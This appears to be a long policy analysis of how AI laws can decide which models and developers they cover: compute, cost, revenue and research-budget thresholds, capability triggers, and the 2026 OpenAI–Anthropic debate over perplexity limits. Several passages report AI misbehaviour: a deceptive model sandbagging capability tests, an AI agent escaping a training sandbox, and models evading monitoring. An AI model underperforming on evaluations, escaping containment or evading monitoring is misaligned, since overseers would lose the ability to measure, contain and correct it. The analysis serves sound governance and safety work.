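A frontier-relative threshold rises even if no one has learned more about the risks or adapted to them. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the largest run keeps growing at that rate and algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the effective compute of the best exempt model grows 15-fold a year. Knowledge and defences would have to improve remarkably fast to justify that increase on safety grounds.

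A threshold tied to the frontier is easier to justify if the law aims to study the newest models. Heim and Koessler distinguish between covering only models above the current frontier, covering those at it, and adding a safety margin below it. Covering only the largest models focuses attention on those most likely to have unknown abilities, but it may miss dangerous models below the threshold.

Heim and Koessler read the AI Act as a law about a moving frontier because it refers to the "most advanced" models. They argue that if legislators had meant the most advanced models of a particular date, the Act would have named the date to make the law clear to companies. A threshold set at a tenth of Astra's compute would be about nine times the present European one and close to the 10^26 that Erben and colleagues recommended. Kumar and Manning note that whether a relative threshold is better depends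 on whether a model's risk comes partly from how close it is to the largest training run, for instance because nobody yet understands the newest models.

### A threshold that rises every day

A threshold can also rise on a published schedule, regardless of how large the biggest training run is. One proposal, posted on an AI safety forum, has two thresholds. Government inspectors would have to oversee training above the lower one, and training above the upper one would be forbidden by default. Both thresholds would rise slightly every day. This is meant to avoid the sudden jump in capabilities that might follow if governments paused AI development and then lifted the pause all at once.

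The proposal does not give a daily rate. An increase of 0.1% a day would multiply the threshold by 1.44 in a year. To match fivefold yearly growth in the largest training runs, the threshold would have to rise by about 0.44% a day.

If researchers found a way to train models with much less compute, a neutral international board of experts could also vote to lower both thresholds through a fast but formal procedure. Increases would need no vote. If the thresholds rose 0.1% a day and training efficiency tripled each year, the effective compute allowed below them would grow 4.3-fold a year unless the board lowered them. A single breakthrough such as the Transformer would give the board an obvious occasion to vote, but a long series of small improvements might not.

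The proposal counts compute much more strictly than existing laws do. A model's total includes the compute used to train the models it started from, any models that generated its training data, and all of their predecessors in turn, going back to before September 2021. This would stop developers from avoiding the rule through distillation. It would also make totals grow with each generation, even if the new training runs were no larger, so some of the threshold's daily increase would only offset that growth.

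### Cost tests

California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would initially have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if that computing cost more than $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) explain in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that legislators added the cost minimum after critics objected that, as computing became cheaper, many models besides frontier ones would exceed 10^26 operations.

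The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), whose full text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, would have required developers to calculate training cost using the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training. A company with its own chips or a large discount therefore could not have avoided the law by reporting a lower bill. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold but, according to Inside Global Tech, not the dollar threshold, which was to rise only with inflation.

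At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million, so $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. At the higher H100 rental prices of November 2026, $100 million buys only 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The table shows how much compute $100 million would buy from each starting point if a dollar bought 1.3 times as much each year as the year before.

| Years from start | Starting from 2024 prices | Starting from November 2026 rents |
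|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 4.8 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 8.1 × 10^25 |
| 5 | 5.3 × 10^26 | 1.8 × 10^26 |
| 8 | 1.2 × 10^27 | 3.9 × 10^26 |

A model had to exceed both figures, so the higher one at any time decided whether the bill applied. If compute prices start at their 2024 level, the cost test sets the limit from the beginning, and after eight years it would exempt a run larger than Astra's. If they start at the recent rents, the 10^26 figure would set the limit for almost three years, and the cost test would set it after that. With 3% annual inflation, the permitted compute would grow slightly faster, at 1.34-fold a year.

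Whether the bill covered a run could depend on when the run started. A run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would have cost $84 million at 2024 prices and been exempt, but at November 2026 rental prices it would cost about $250 million and be covered. Developers would know before starting a run whether it was covered, which they could not know under a frontier-relative threshold, but they could not know a year ahead.

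The cost test exempts models that become cheaper to train because of efficiency gains as well as falling compute prices. If each year training efficiency triples and a dollar buys 1.3 times as much compute, a $100 million run after five years would match one that would have cost about $90 billion at the start. The bill would have exempted that model just as it would a small project.

A cost test keeps cheaper chips from increasing the number of regulated developers, but the number can still grow as companies spend more. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates of the cost of the most expensive training run to date, which have risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, to hundreds of millions of dollars. The companies just behind the leader are probably spending more too, and some of them will pass $100 million.

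New York's legislature applied the same figure to developers as well as to models. The RAISE Act as first passed covered companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). A company's total can only grow, so a developer that passed the threshold would have stayed above it even if each new model cost less.

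### Revenue and research budgets

California's SB 53 kept the 10^26 figure but replaced the cost test with a revenue test. The full set of duties applies only to developers that, together with their affiliates (companies under common control with them), had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. An earlier version set the revenue threshold at $100 million. *SB 53 FAQs*, a guide to that version, says only two developers were then known to meet both the compute and revenue conditions. Legislators raised the revenue threshold to answer opponents of the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis, and also removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer.

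Developers with less revenue have lighter duties. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Their reports on new frontier models need only include basic facts, such as the intended uses, and not a summary of catastrophic risk assessments. At recent compute rental prices, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $200 million, so such a developer would probably be a well-funded start-up with few customers.

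New York's amended act uses the same two figures. The bill (New York State Senate, 2026) exempts academic research by accredited universities in the state, whatever the size of their models. Large developers must file an ownership statement every two years and share the cost of the office that supervises them. The office will publish a list of developers that have filed, which should show who the law covers once it takes effect.

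For now, outsiders have to guess which developers meet the thresholds. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories within Google and Meta as the best-resourced frontier developers. All five should pass the revenue test, because affiliates' revenue counts. OpenAI and xAI are known to have trained models with more than 10^26 FLOP, and Anthropic probably has. Google and Meta may have too, but they have not published enough to confirm it.

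Many of the duties do not apply to a large company's smaller models. The law requires transparency reports only for frontier models, so if most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, it did not require reports on them, regardless of Anthropic's revenue.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would drop the compute condition. Their proposal, published by the Carnegie Endowment in 2025, would regulate companies the way American law regulates many banks and insurers. In their sample wording, the law covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier. They do not insist on the $1 billion figure, and suggest that a legislature could count only spending on compute or combine several tests.

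They argue that the companies at the frontier change more slowly than the models do, so legislators would not have to update the test as often. The test would also avoid some difficult questions about counting. Suppose a regulated model invents a better training method, and its developer uses the method to train a new model below the compute threshold. A law based on the company's budget would cover both models, while a law based on training compute would need a rule for whether the first model's duties also apply to the second.

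Some dangers do not come from any one model. A company may fail to protect a secret training method from a foreign government, or let a disloyal employee sabotage its safety systems. It may run dozens of small models together as a system that can do more than any of them alone. It can also be hard to say when a modified model counts as new. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that companies report at regular intervals on new capabilities in any of their models, and whenever they make a major decision between those reports. The law would then not need to define a new model.

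A company might split its research among subsidiaries to stay under the $1 billion threshold. American law already has ways to treat companies under common control as one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such evasion to be obvious when so few companies are near the frontier. A legislature that does not want to rely on spending alone could keep a compute threshold but apply the duties to the whole company once it has trained one model above that threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this a sensible intermediate step, and SB 53 already does this in part.

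The next table sets out roughly whom each test covers at present and whom it leaves out.

| Test | Developers probably covered | Capable developers left out |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the largest run | OpenAI, xAI, probably Anthropic, perhaps Google and Meta | Developers that come close to the leaders with much less compute |
| SB 1047's $100 million and 10^26 FLOP | Much the same companies at recent rents | The same developers and, as prices fall, some with runs above 10^26 |
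| Full duties under SB 53 and RAISE | Much the same companies | The same developers, and start-ups with revenue below $500 million |
| $1 billion research budget | Five to ten American companies | Developers with efficient methods and smaller budgets |

DeepSeek in early 2025 is the clearest example of a developer that most of these tests would not cover. The training run behind R1 was far below both 10^26 FLOP and a tenth of the largest run, and its compute would have cost a little over $2 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. DeepSeek's whole research budget was certainly larger, but it would have needed to be several hundred times that amount to reach $1 billion. A start-up that spends heavily before it has customers could meet the research-spending threshold and still be a small developer under SB 53.

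### When a cheaper model arrives outside the rule

A capability that is dangerous when a large company first reaches it is still dangerous when a smaller developer reaches it with a cheaper model. Every design in this section eventually exempts the smaller developer. Ball raised this objection to rising thresholds in his 2024 Hyperdimensional essay, and it applies equally to the proposal he wrote with Ramakrishnan a year later.

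With a one-tenth threshold, the delay is easy to estimate. If the largest run grows by a factor of r each year and efficiency by a factor of g, a developer just below the threshold can match today's largest run after t years, where

(r × g)^t = 10

If r is 5 and g is 3, that takes about 10 months. The known record has grown more slowly recently, only doubling between Grok 4 in July 2025 and Astra in 2026. If r is 2, the delay is about 15 months. With Ho's best guess of 10 for g, the delay is seven to nine months, depending on r. A small developer may take longer because it first has to learn the methods leading companies keep secret.

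Supporters of these designs can reply, as Pilz and colleagues argue, that large developers usually reach a capability first, which gives society a warning and time to prepare. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that the most advanced models will probably be among the best tools for defence. On this view, a regulator protects the public better by knowing a few companies very well than by knowing hundreds of developers slightly.

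The reply depends on somebody noticing the ability, but a company may not test for the right one, or may use a model internally for months before telling anyone. SB 53 addresses part of this problem by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. That requirement does not cover an exempt developer that develops the ability first.

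Preparation can also take longer than the delay, even when everyone knows what to do. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks from patches, quickly enough to exploit the flaws before the fixes reached users. Safeguards at the largest AI companies do not prevent this, because an attacker can run a downloaded model without using those companies' systems.

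Scher and colleagues fear that there may be no adequate defence to prepare against some biological weapons. A warning then helps only if governments use it to stop other developers from reaching the same capability, which means extending the rule to the developers it was designed to exempt.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread widely, and say they have no very good answer to that problem. If only a manageable number of companies behind the frontier could build such models, a second set of rules might cover them. Strict limits on owning and using powerful models would be one response to wider spread, but Ball and Ramakrishnan see them as a threat to personal liberty and doubt they would work for long without close cooperation between countries. They are more confident about spending heavily to make critical infrastructure harder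 to attack.

California's legislature made the same concession in SB 53's findings, which state that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Legislators introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. If a new law took as long, most or all of a delay of 7 to 15 months would pass before it took effect.

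## Triggers based on capability

If a small developer can reach a dangerous ability within about a year of the leaders, a legislature may prefer to base legal duties on the ability itself. A capability trigger imposes a duty on the developer of any model that shows a specified ability in tests, whatever its training compute. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) noted that several AI companies were using such triggers but no regulator was. The AI Act's test of "high-impact capabilities" is close to a capability trigger, but in practice a provider's duty to notify still depends on compute.

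### From an ability to a duty

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, lists model capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. If a model reaches one of these capabilities, the company is supposed to have the safeguards in place before it goes ahead. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar policies. In 2024 the three policies mainly covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously.

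To turn such a policy into law, a legislature would have to define the ability, choose a test, set a threshold score, decide who runs the test and when, and attach a duty to the result. The definition has to be fairly precise. "Helps people make biological weapons" could describe a good textbook, so the law would need to state who gets the help and how much more they can do with it.

Koessler and colleagues suggest deriving the passing score from an acceptable level of risk. American aviation rules, for example, allow a failure that would prevent a safe landing at most once in a billion flight hours. A regulator would set a similar limit for AI, trace the steps by which an ability could lead to harm, and work out how capable a model can be before the estimated risk exceeds the limit.

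Suppose a government accepts one extra successful biological attack per thousand years and expects 20 serious attempts a year. A model may then raise each attempt's chance of success by at most 1 in 20,000. No experiment with volunteers could detect an effect that small, so testers have to examine parts of the task, such as fixing a failed laboratory procedure, and someone has to use judgement to choose the passing score. Koessler and colleagues accept this and want risk estimates to inform capability thresholds but not determine them. They criticise companies for asking mostly whether a capability could cause great harm and seldom how likely that harm is.

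Under a company policy, the company chooses the tests and usually runs them. Anthropic evaluated its Claude Mythos Preview model under its policy in 2026. It combined many benchmark results into one score, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the method. Epoch AI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also tested the model before its release. A law would probably have to let someone other than the company choose at least the test and the passing score.

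### The same models by another route

In theory, a capability trigger captures exactly the same models as a ratcheting threshold that a regulator adjusts perfectly. Suppose a model's test score depends only on its training compute, C, and on the methods available in year t, which all developers share. The regulator lowers the threshold, T, each year so that a model trained with T operations just reaches the passing score, K:

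f(T, t) = K

Since more compute gives a higher score, a model reaches T exactly when it reaches K. A legislator who wants to cover every model with a given ability could choose either rule.

A capability trigger doesn't require regulators to estimate g, the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. Two regulators who assume gains of 1.8x and 5.3x would set compute thresholds about 220 times apart after five years. If they used the same test and passing score instead, they would capture the same models regardless of g. A capability trigger also works after a sudden advance like the Transformer, which a schedule would miss.

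But the trigger doesn't reduce the burden on small developers. As an ability becomes cheaper, more people can train a model that has it, and they face the same duties under either rule. If the ability takes 10^25 FLOP today and g is 3, in five years a run that reaches it will cost about $23,000, and a university group that can afford the run will have the same duties a large company had at the start. The trigger may even burden more people, because a group well below a compute threshold knows that it is exempt, while under a capability trigger it may have to test its model to find out.

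### Where the equivalence fails

A compute threshold can misclassify developers whose methods are more or less efficient than the regulator assumed. In this example, the ratcheting threshold is 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP after two years with g at 3. A developer three times as efficient as assumed could reach the ability with 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP and stay below the threshold. A developer a third as efficient as assumed could use 2 × 10^24 FLOP and be subject to the duties without having the ability. A good test of the ability itself would classify both correctly.

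A single compute threshold also cannot track several abilities at once. If the compute needed for hacking falls tenfold a year and the compute needed for biological work only twofold, two abilities that both take 10^25 FLOP today will take 10^22 and 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP after three years. A threshold low enough to cover the hacking models would also cover many other models. With capability triggers, the law can use a separate test for each ability.

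Models can also improve after pre-training, through reinforcement learning or longer reasoning, with little or no change in their recorded compute. A capability trigger can account for these gains only if someone retests the model with the new methods.

These differences all favour a capability trigger, but timing favours a compute threshold. A developer can test a model's capabilities only after training at least part of it, which matters most if the law bans creating the model.

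Neither rule keeps risk constant as society adapts. A regulator with a capability trigger would still have to review the passing score, although it would no longer need to account for g.

### What a test result can establish

A passing score on an ordinary benchmark soon becomes outdated. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. A trigger set at 85% in 2020 would have covered GPT-4 and both of the later OpenAI models in the newsletter's list. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% is impossible without cheating, and a trigger set at 95% would never have applied to a legitimate result.

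An index that combines many benchmarks lasts longer than a single benchmark, because its managers can add harder tests. Scores near the threshold are still uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 with a range of 151.5 to 158.4, so a regulator could not be sure whether the model had crossed a trigger set at 155. Companies can also maintain their own versions of an index. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's for internal use and added so many private benchmarks that the two versions' scores are not directly comparable. A general index may also hide a sharp improvement in one dangerous skill, because it measures overall ability.

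Showing that a model lacks an ability is harder than showing that it has one. If a model fails 100 independent attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who can run 1,000 attempts and recognise a success would expect about 30 successes. More attempts narrow the range, but they cannot rule out that a different prompt would succeed more often. Heim and Koessler note that small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change the answers, and that researchers disagree about what counts as an adequate test.

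A legal trigger also gives developers a reason to want low scores on capability tests. Companies normally want high scores because customers compare them. If a high score brings expensive duties, a company could choose tests on which its model does poorly or train the model to fail them. Heim and Koessler add that a deceptive model might deliberately underperform, or "sandbag", without its developer's knowledge. An outside evaluator can try to bring out abilities that the first test missed, but this takes access to the model and expertise that many regulators lack.

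### Transformer's argument about small firms

Gavin Newsom, the governor who vetoed SB 1047, had asked whether a law should be based on a system's actual risks instead of its cost and compute. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, Transformer's 2024 article, replied that testing for risk without a compute filter would hurt start-ups most. Someone would have to run expensive tests on every new model, including thousands that plainly pose no danger, and many start-ups, unlike large companies, could not afford this.

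If a full set of tests costs $100,000, as assumed earlier, testing the 33 models known to be above 10^25 FLOP would cost $3.3 million. Testing every model above 10^23 FLOP would cost roughly $75 million to $190 million, based on a crude estimate of 750 to 1,900 such models by the end of 2026. The cost to each developer matters even more than the total. At recent rental prices, the tests would cost 0.5% as much as a 10^25 FLOP run, 48% as much as a 10^23 run, and almost five times as much as a 10^22 run.

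A Transformer article proposed testing models somewhat larger than the current leaders and raising the threshold if the tests found nothing dangerous. That suits a regulator who wants to know when an ability first appears. The article deliberately left open what to do once smaller models have the ability too. At that point the smaller models are no longer clearly harmless, and exempting them from testing to save money provides less safety than it did in 2024.

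### When the danger comes before the result

In September 2026, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped a training sandbox, an environment meant to keep the agent away from other systems (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). A trigger that applied only when a company released a model, or one that required tests at the end of training, would have come too late, because the agent escaped before training ended.

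A regulator could also require tests during training. If a developer had to test its model each time training compute doubled, a run that went from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP would include six tests. These would probably catch steady improvement, though an ability could still appear between tests. Testing a partly trained model also means giving it tasks that might reveal dangerous behaviour, so the developer needs a secure environment before the tests begin.

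A duty to provide that environment has to depend on something the developer knows in advance, such as planned compute. But early coverage alone would not have prevented the September escape. OpenAI's largest known run is far above every threshold in current law, and the company's sandbox failed. For this kind of accident, a regulator has to use compute to decide which developers need containment, and can then use a capability trigger to identify when ordinary containment is no longer adequate.

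### Effective compute and loss

Effective compute and loss fall between the FLOP count and a test of a dangerous ability, and both partly account for better methods. The table gives Heim and Koessler's rough ratings from 2024.

| | Training compute | Loss | Effective compute | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with risk | Medium | Medium to high | Medium to high | Medium to high |
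| Ease of measurement | High | Medium to high | Medium | Medium |
| Difficulty of evasion | High | High | Medium | Low to medium |
| Known before training | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ease of outside checks | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |

Heim and Koessler advise against using effective compute in regulation largely because there is no agreed measure of performance. A developer must choose a measure before it can say that a model has four times the effective compute of GPT-4. If the measure is loss, effective compute is easy to calculate but, despite its name, may be no better a guide to harm than ordinary training compute. If the measure is a set of practical tests, the result is more relevant but has all the problems of a capability trigger. The developer must also decide whether to measure before or after fine-tuning and which prompting techniques to allow.

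They do see a use for effective compute inside companies, which know their own methods and can use it to decide when to pause a training run for safety tests. They think that, with a standard set of benchmarks, it could eventually become something like GDP per person for AI. Two years later, however, OpenAI proposed limits based on loss, the simpler measure.

### OpenAI's proposal for evolving limits

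Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, put forward the measure on 22 November 2026. Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity indicates how well a model predicts text it has not seen in training. It is the exponential of the loss:

loss = −(average of ln p)

perplexity = e^loss

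Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better.

OpenAI measures its models on its own source code, which it keeps out of their training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses on this code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% for the first model to 47% for the third. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, where that probability would be about 50%.

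Under his proposal, developers would agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. This answered a question that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had left open in September, when he called for developers to slow down together. The question was how to measure the pace, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026).

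Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed two principles on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. The first is that limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people should change over time, and may loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is that developers should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and wrote that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

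The proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed it as a fancy way of setting no limits. That seems too harsh, since OpenAI had published commercially sensitive figures and, by its own account, had paused in September even though this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. But the proposal will not restrict anyone until someone chooses a number for the first limit.

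Perplexity improves on compute in one respect, because a fixed limit on loss automatically lowers the amount of compute a developer may use as pre-training methods improve. A better method reaches the same loss with fewer operations. The limit therefore works like a ratcheting threshold adjusted perfectly for progress in pre-training. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that one METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, preferred perplexity to compute for roughly this reason.

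### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting a model's strength after pre-training. But he saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

Loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. The table shows some of Kaplan's figures, as listed in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report by oaoage. The scores come from Anthropic's internal capability index.

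| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |

A limit of 0.89 would have prohibited GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

The pre-training loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, according to Don't Worry About the Vase. Yet Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, about when developers turned to reinforcement learning. A regulator who watched only loss would have concluded that progress had nearly stopped. Pre-training has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so loss may be more informative now, but regulators cannot count on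 that continuing.

Kaplan also objects that developers can change a model's loss through the way they set up training or format the test. This conflicts less than it seems to with Heim and Koessler's earlier rating of loss as hard to evade. Developers who use loss only for research have no reason to make it worse, but a legal limit would give them one.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model gives Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on any text containing a Z is infinite, even though it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick immediately, but there are probably subtler ones, and a company might also change its training objective for good technical reasons that happen to raise the loss.

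Even honest companies' figures are hard to compare. Each company measures loss on its own code, and Kaplan warns that only the slopes of the curves are comparable. Loss per token also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, with a total loss of 800, but one splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800. Their losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. A regulator could remove this difference by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a common test set.

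Kaplan's last objection is that if an agreement limits only pre-training, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that reinforcement learning could turn an existing pre-trained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build still stronger systems. A law could reduce the incentive to shift to reinforcement learning by combining a limit on loss with a cumulative compute threshold, since cumulative compute includes reinforcement learning.

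Companies could also keep inventing better pre-training methods without using them. If the limit later rose, or someone broke it, the stored-up methods could produce a rapid jump in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes a version of this worry to Anthropic. Larsen and colleagues would restrict research on such methods too, much as MIRI's draft treaty does, but they support a perplexity limit even without that restriction. They think an incomplete limit still gains time, and that developers can amend it once it exists.

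Pachocki had conceded several of these points in his essay. According to Larsen and colleagues, he acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, does not correspond to any practical test and leaves out progress after pre-training. He also acknowledged that it has an unknown floor, which is the error that training cannot remove. As a model approaches that floor, even a small fall in loss may represent a large advance, so limits set at equal intervals would not mark equal steps in ability.

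Kaplan would instead measure general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also gives figures of this kind, covering the share of AI research done by AI, the oversight of AI agents, and the division of compute between uses. Several measures together give a fuller picture than loss, but they are harder to turn into one limit, and a company could argue about which of them should count.

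The two companies have not settled on a limit. On 7 December, The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quoted Pachocki telling MIT Technology Review that "we must establish a stopping point". It also noted that Kaplan's reply mentions outside checks, but neither OpenAI essay does.

### Who checks the large companies

Kaplan suggests placing independent evaluators inside the companies. Amodei wants something similar in law. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's principles for legislation, which include risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators with employee-like access.

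METR tried a version of this for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), with extensive access to evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR was free to disclose the removal.

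For a regulator, relying on an evaluator is better than relying on the company's own figures, but the public has to trust the evaluator's judgement. Researchers at both organisations also remained unsure how to interpret the evidence. A government evaluator could have the right to see everything and keep it confidential, but it would still have to interpret ambiguous evidence. A FLOP count has faults, but it requires much less interpretation.

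### Compute first, then capability

Koessler and colleagues would keep compute as the first filter and let capability thresholds determine whether a developer must add safeguards or even pause. Ideally, risk estimates would determine this, but they are not yet reliable enough. Heim and Koessler consider it misguided to debate whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds, because a regulator needs compute thresholds to decide which models to test.

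The design depends on compute being at least a rough indicator of capability. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that this link was weakening as companies turned from larger pre-training runs to reasoning at inference time. Pre-training has since improved, which makes the warning less urgent, but models such as DeepSeek-R1 show that a filter set at the compute level of the leading models will miss some that are nearly as capable.

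A regulator can allow for this by setting the filter lower. Suppose an ability takes a typical developer 10^25 FLOP, the best developers need only a third of that, g is 3, and the regulator updates the filter once a year. A filter at a ninth of the typical requirement, or 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, would cover the best developers until the next update. It would also have covered R1, at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

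Scher and colleagues estimated that 50 to 100 models were above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Testing all of them at $100,000 each would have cost $5 million to $10 million, which is small compared with the cost of training them. Most would probably not have reached the trigger, and their developers would have had no duties beyond that one round of tests. Under a one-step rule, the developer of a harmless model included by mistake might carry the full duties for years.

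The regulator still has to lower the filter over time. If it stays at 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP while efficiency triples each year, then two years later the best developers will need only about a third of that compute to reach the ability. If the regulator keeps lowering the filter, the tests eventually become unaffordable for the people it covers. A two-step design therefore reduces the harm from choosing wrongly between a static and a ratcheting threshold, but the regulator still has to choose.

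A cheap screening test could postpone the problem of how much it costs to fully examine every model. As an illustration, if 1,000 developers each ran a $1,000 automated test, and 50 of their models scored high enough to need the full $100,000 examination, the total would be $6 million, compared with $100 million for examining all 1,000 models in full. However, a cheap standard test is the easiest kind to cheat on.

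### Models below the compute threshold

A law can keep its compute threshold high and give the regulator another way to cover smaller models. The AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. Some versions of SB 1047 would have automatically covered models with capabilities similar to those of models above the threshold. Transformer called that clause a bit of a fudge but thought it acceptable in such a fast-moving field. The clause would have left developers less certain than designation does, because each would have had to judge whether its own model was similar enough, instead of the Commission deciding.

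Either way, somebody has to test the small model first. If the law requires the developer to do it, a group that spent $23,000 on training would have to raise $100,000 for testing and, for some abilities, find a biologist. It would also need test questions that may contain dangerous information, which a government would be reluctant to distribute to thousands of people.

If the group started from another company's model, that company might be better placed to test what modified versions could do. It cannot foresee every modification, though, and the group may have trained its model from scratch. Sites that distribute models could refuse to list untested ones, but developers could publish them elsewhere.

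A public laboratory is probably the best choice for testing models that anyone can download. It could choose candidates by their benchmark scores and number of downloads, keep the dangerous test questions secret, and charge large developers for the cost, as New York will do to fund its supervisory office. The laboratory would need more staff than the Commission has now, and it would often learn of a model only after publication, when nobody can recall the copies. Testing models before publication would avoid this delay, but every small developer whose model might have the ability would then have to wait for the laboratory.

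Capability triggers are even harder to apply to models that their developers keep private. Someone who trains a model to misuse it will not submit it for testing, and authorities cannot learn from a capability trigger that the model exists. A cloud company can at least notice the compute used in training, as long as the run is large enough.
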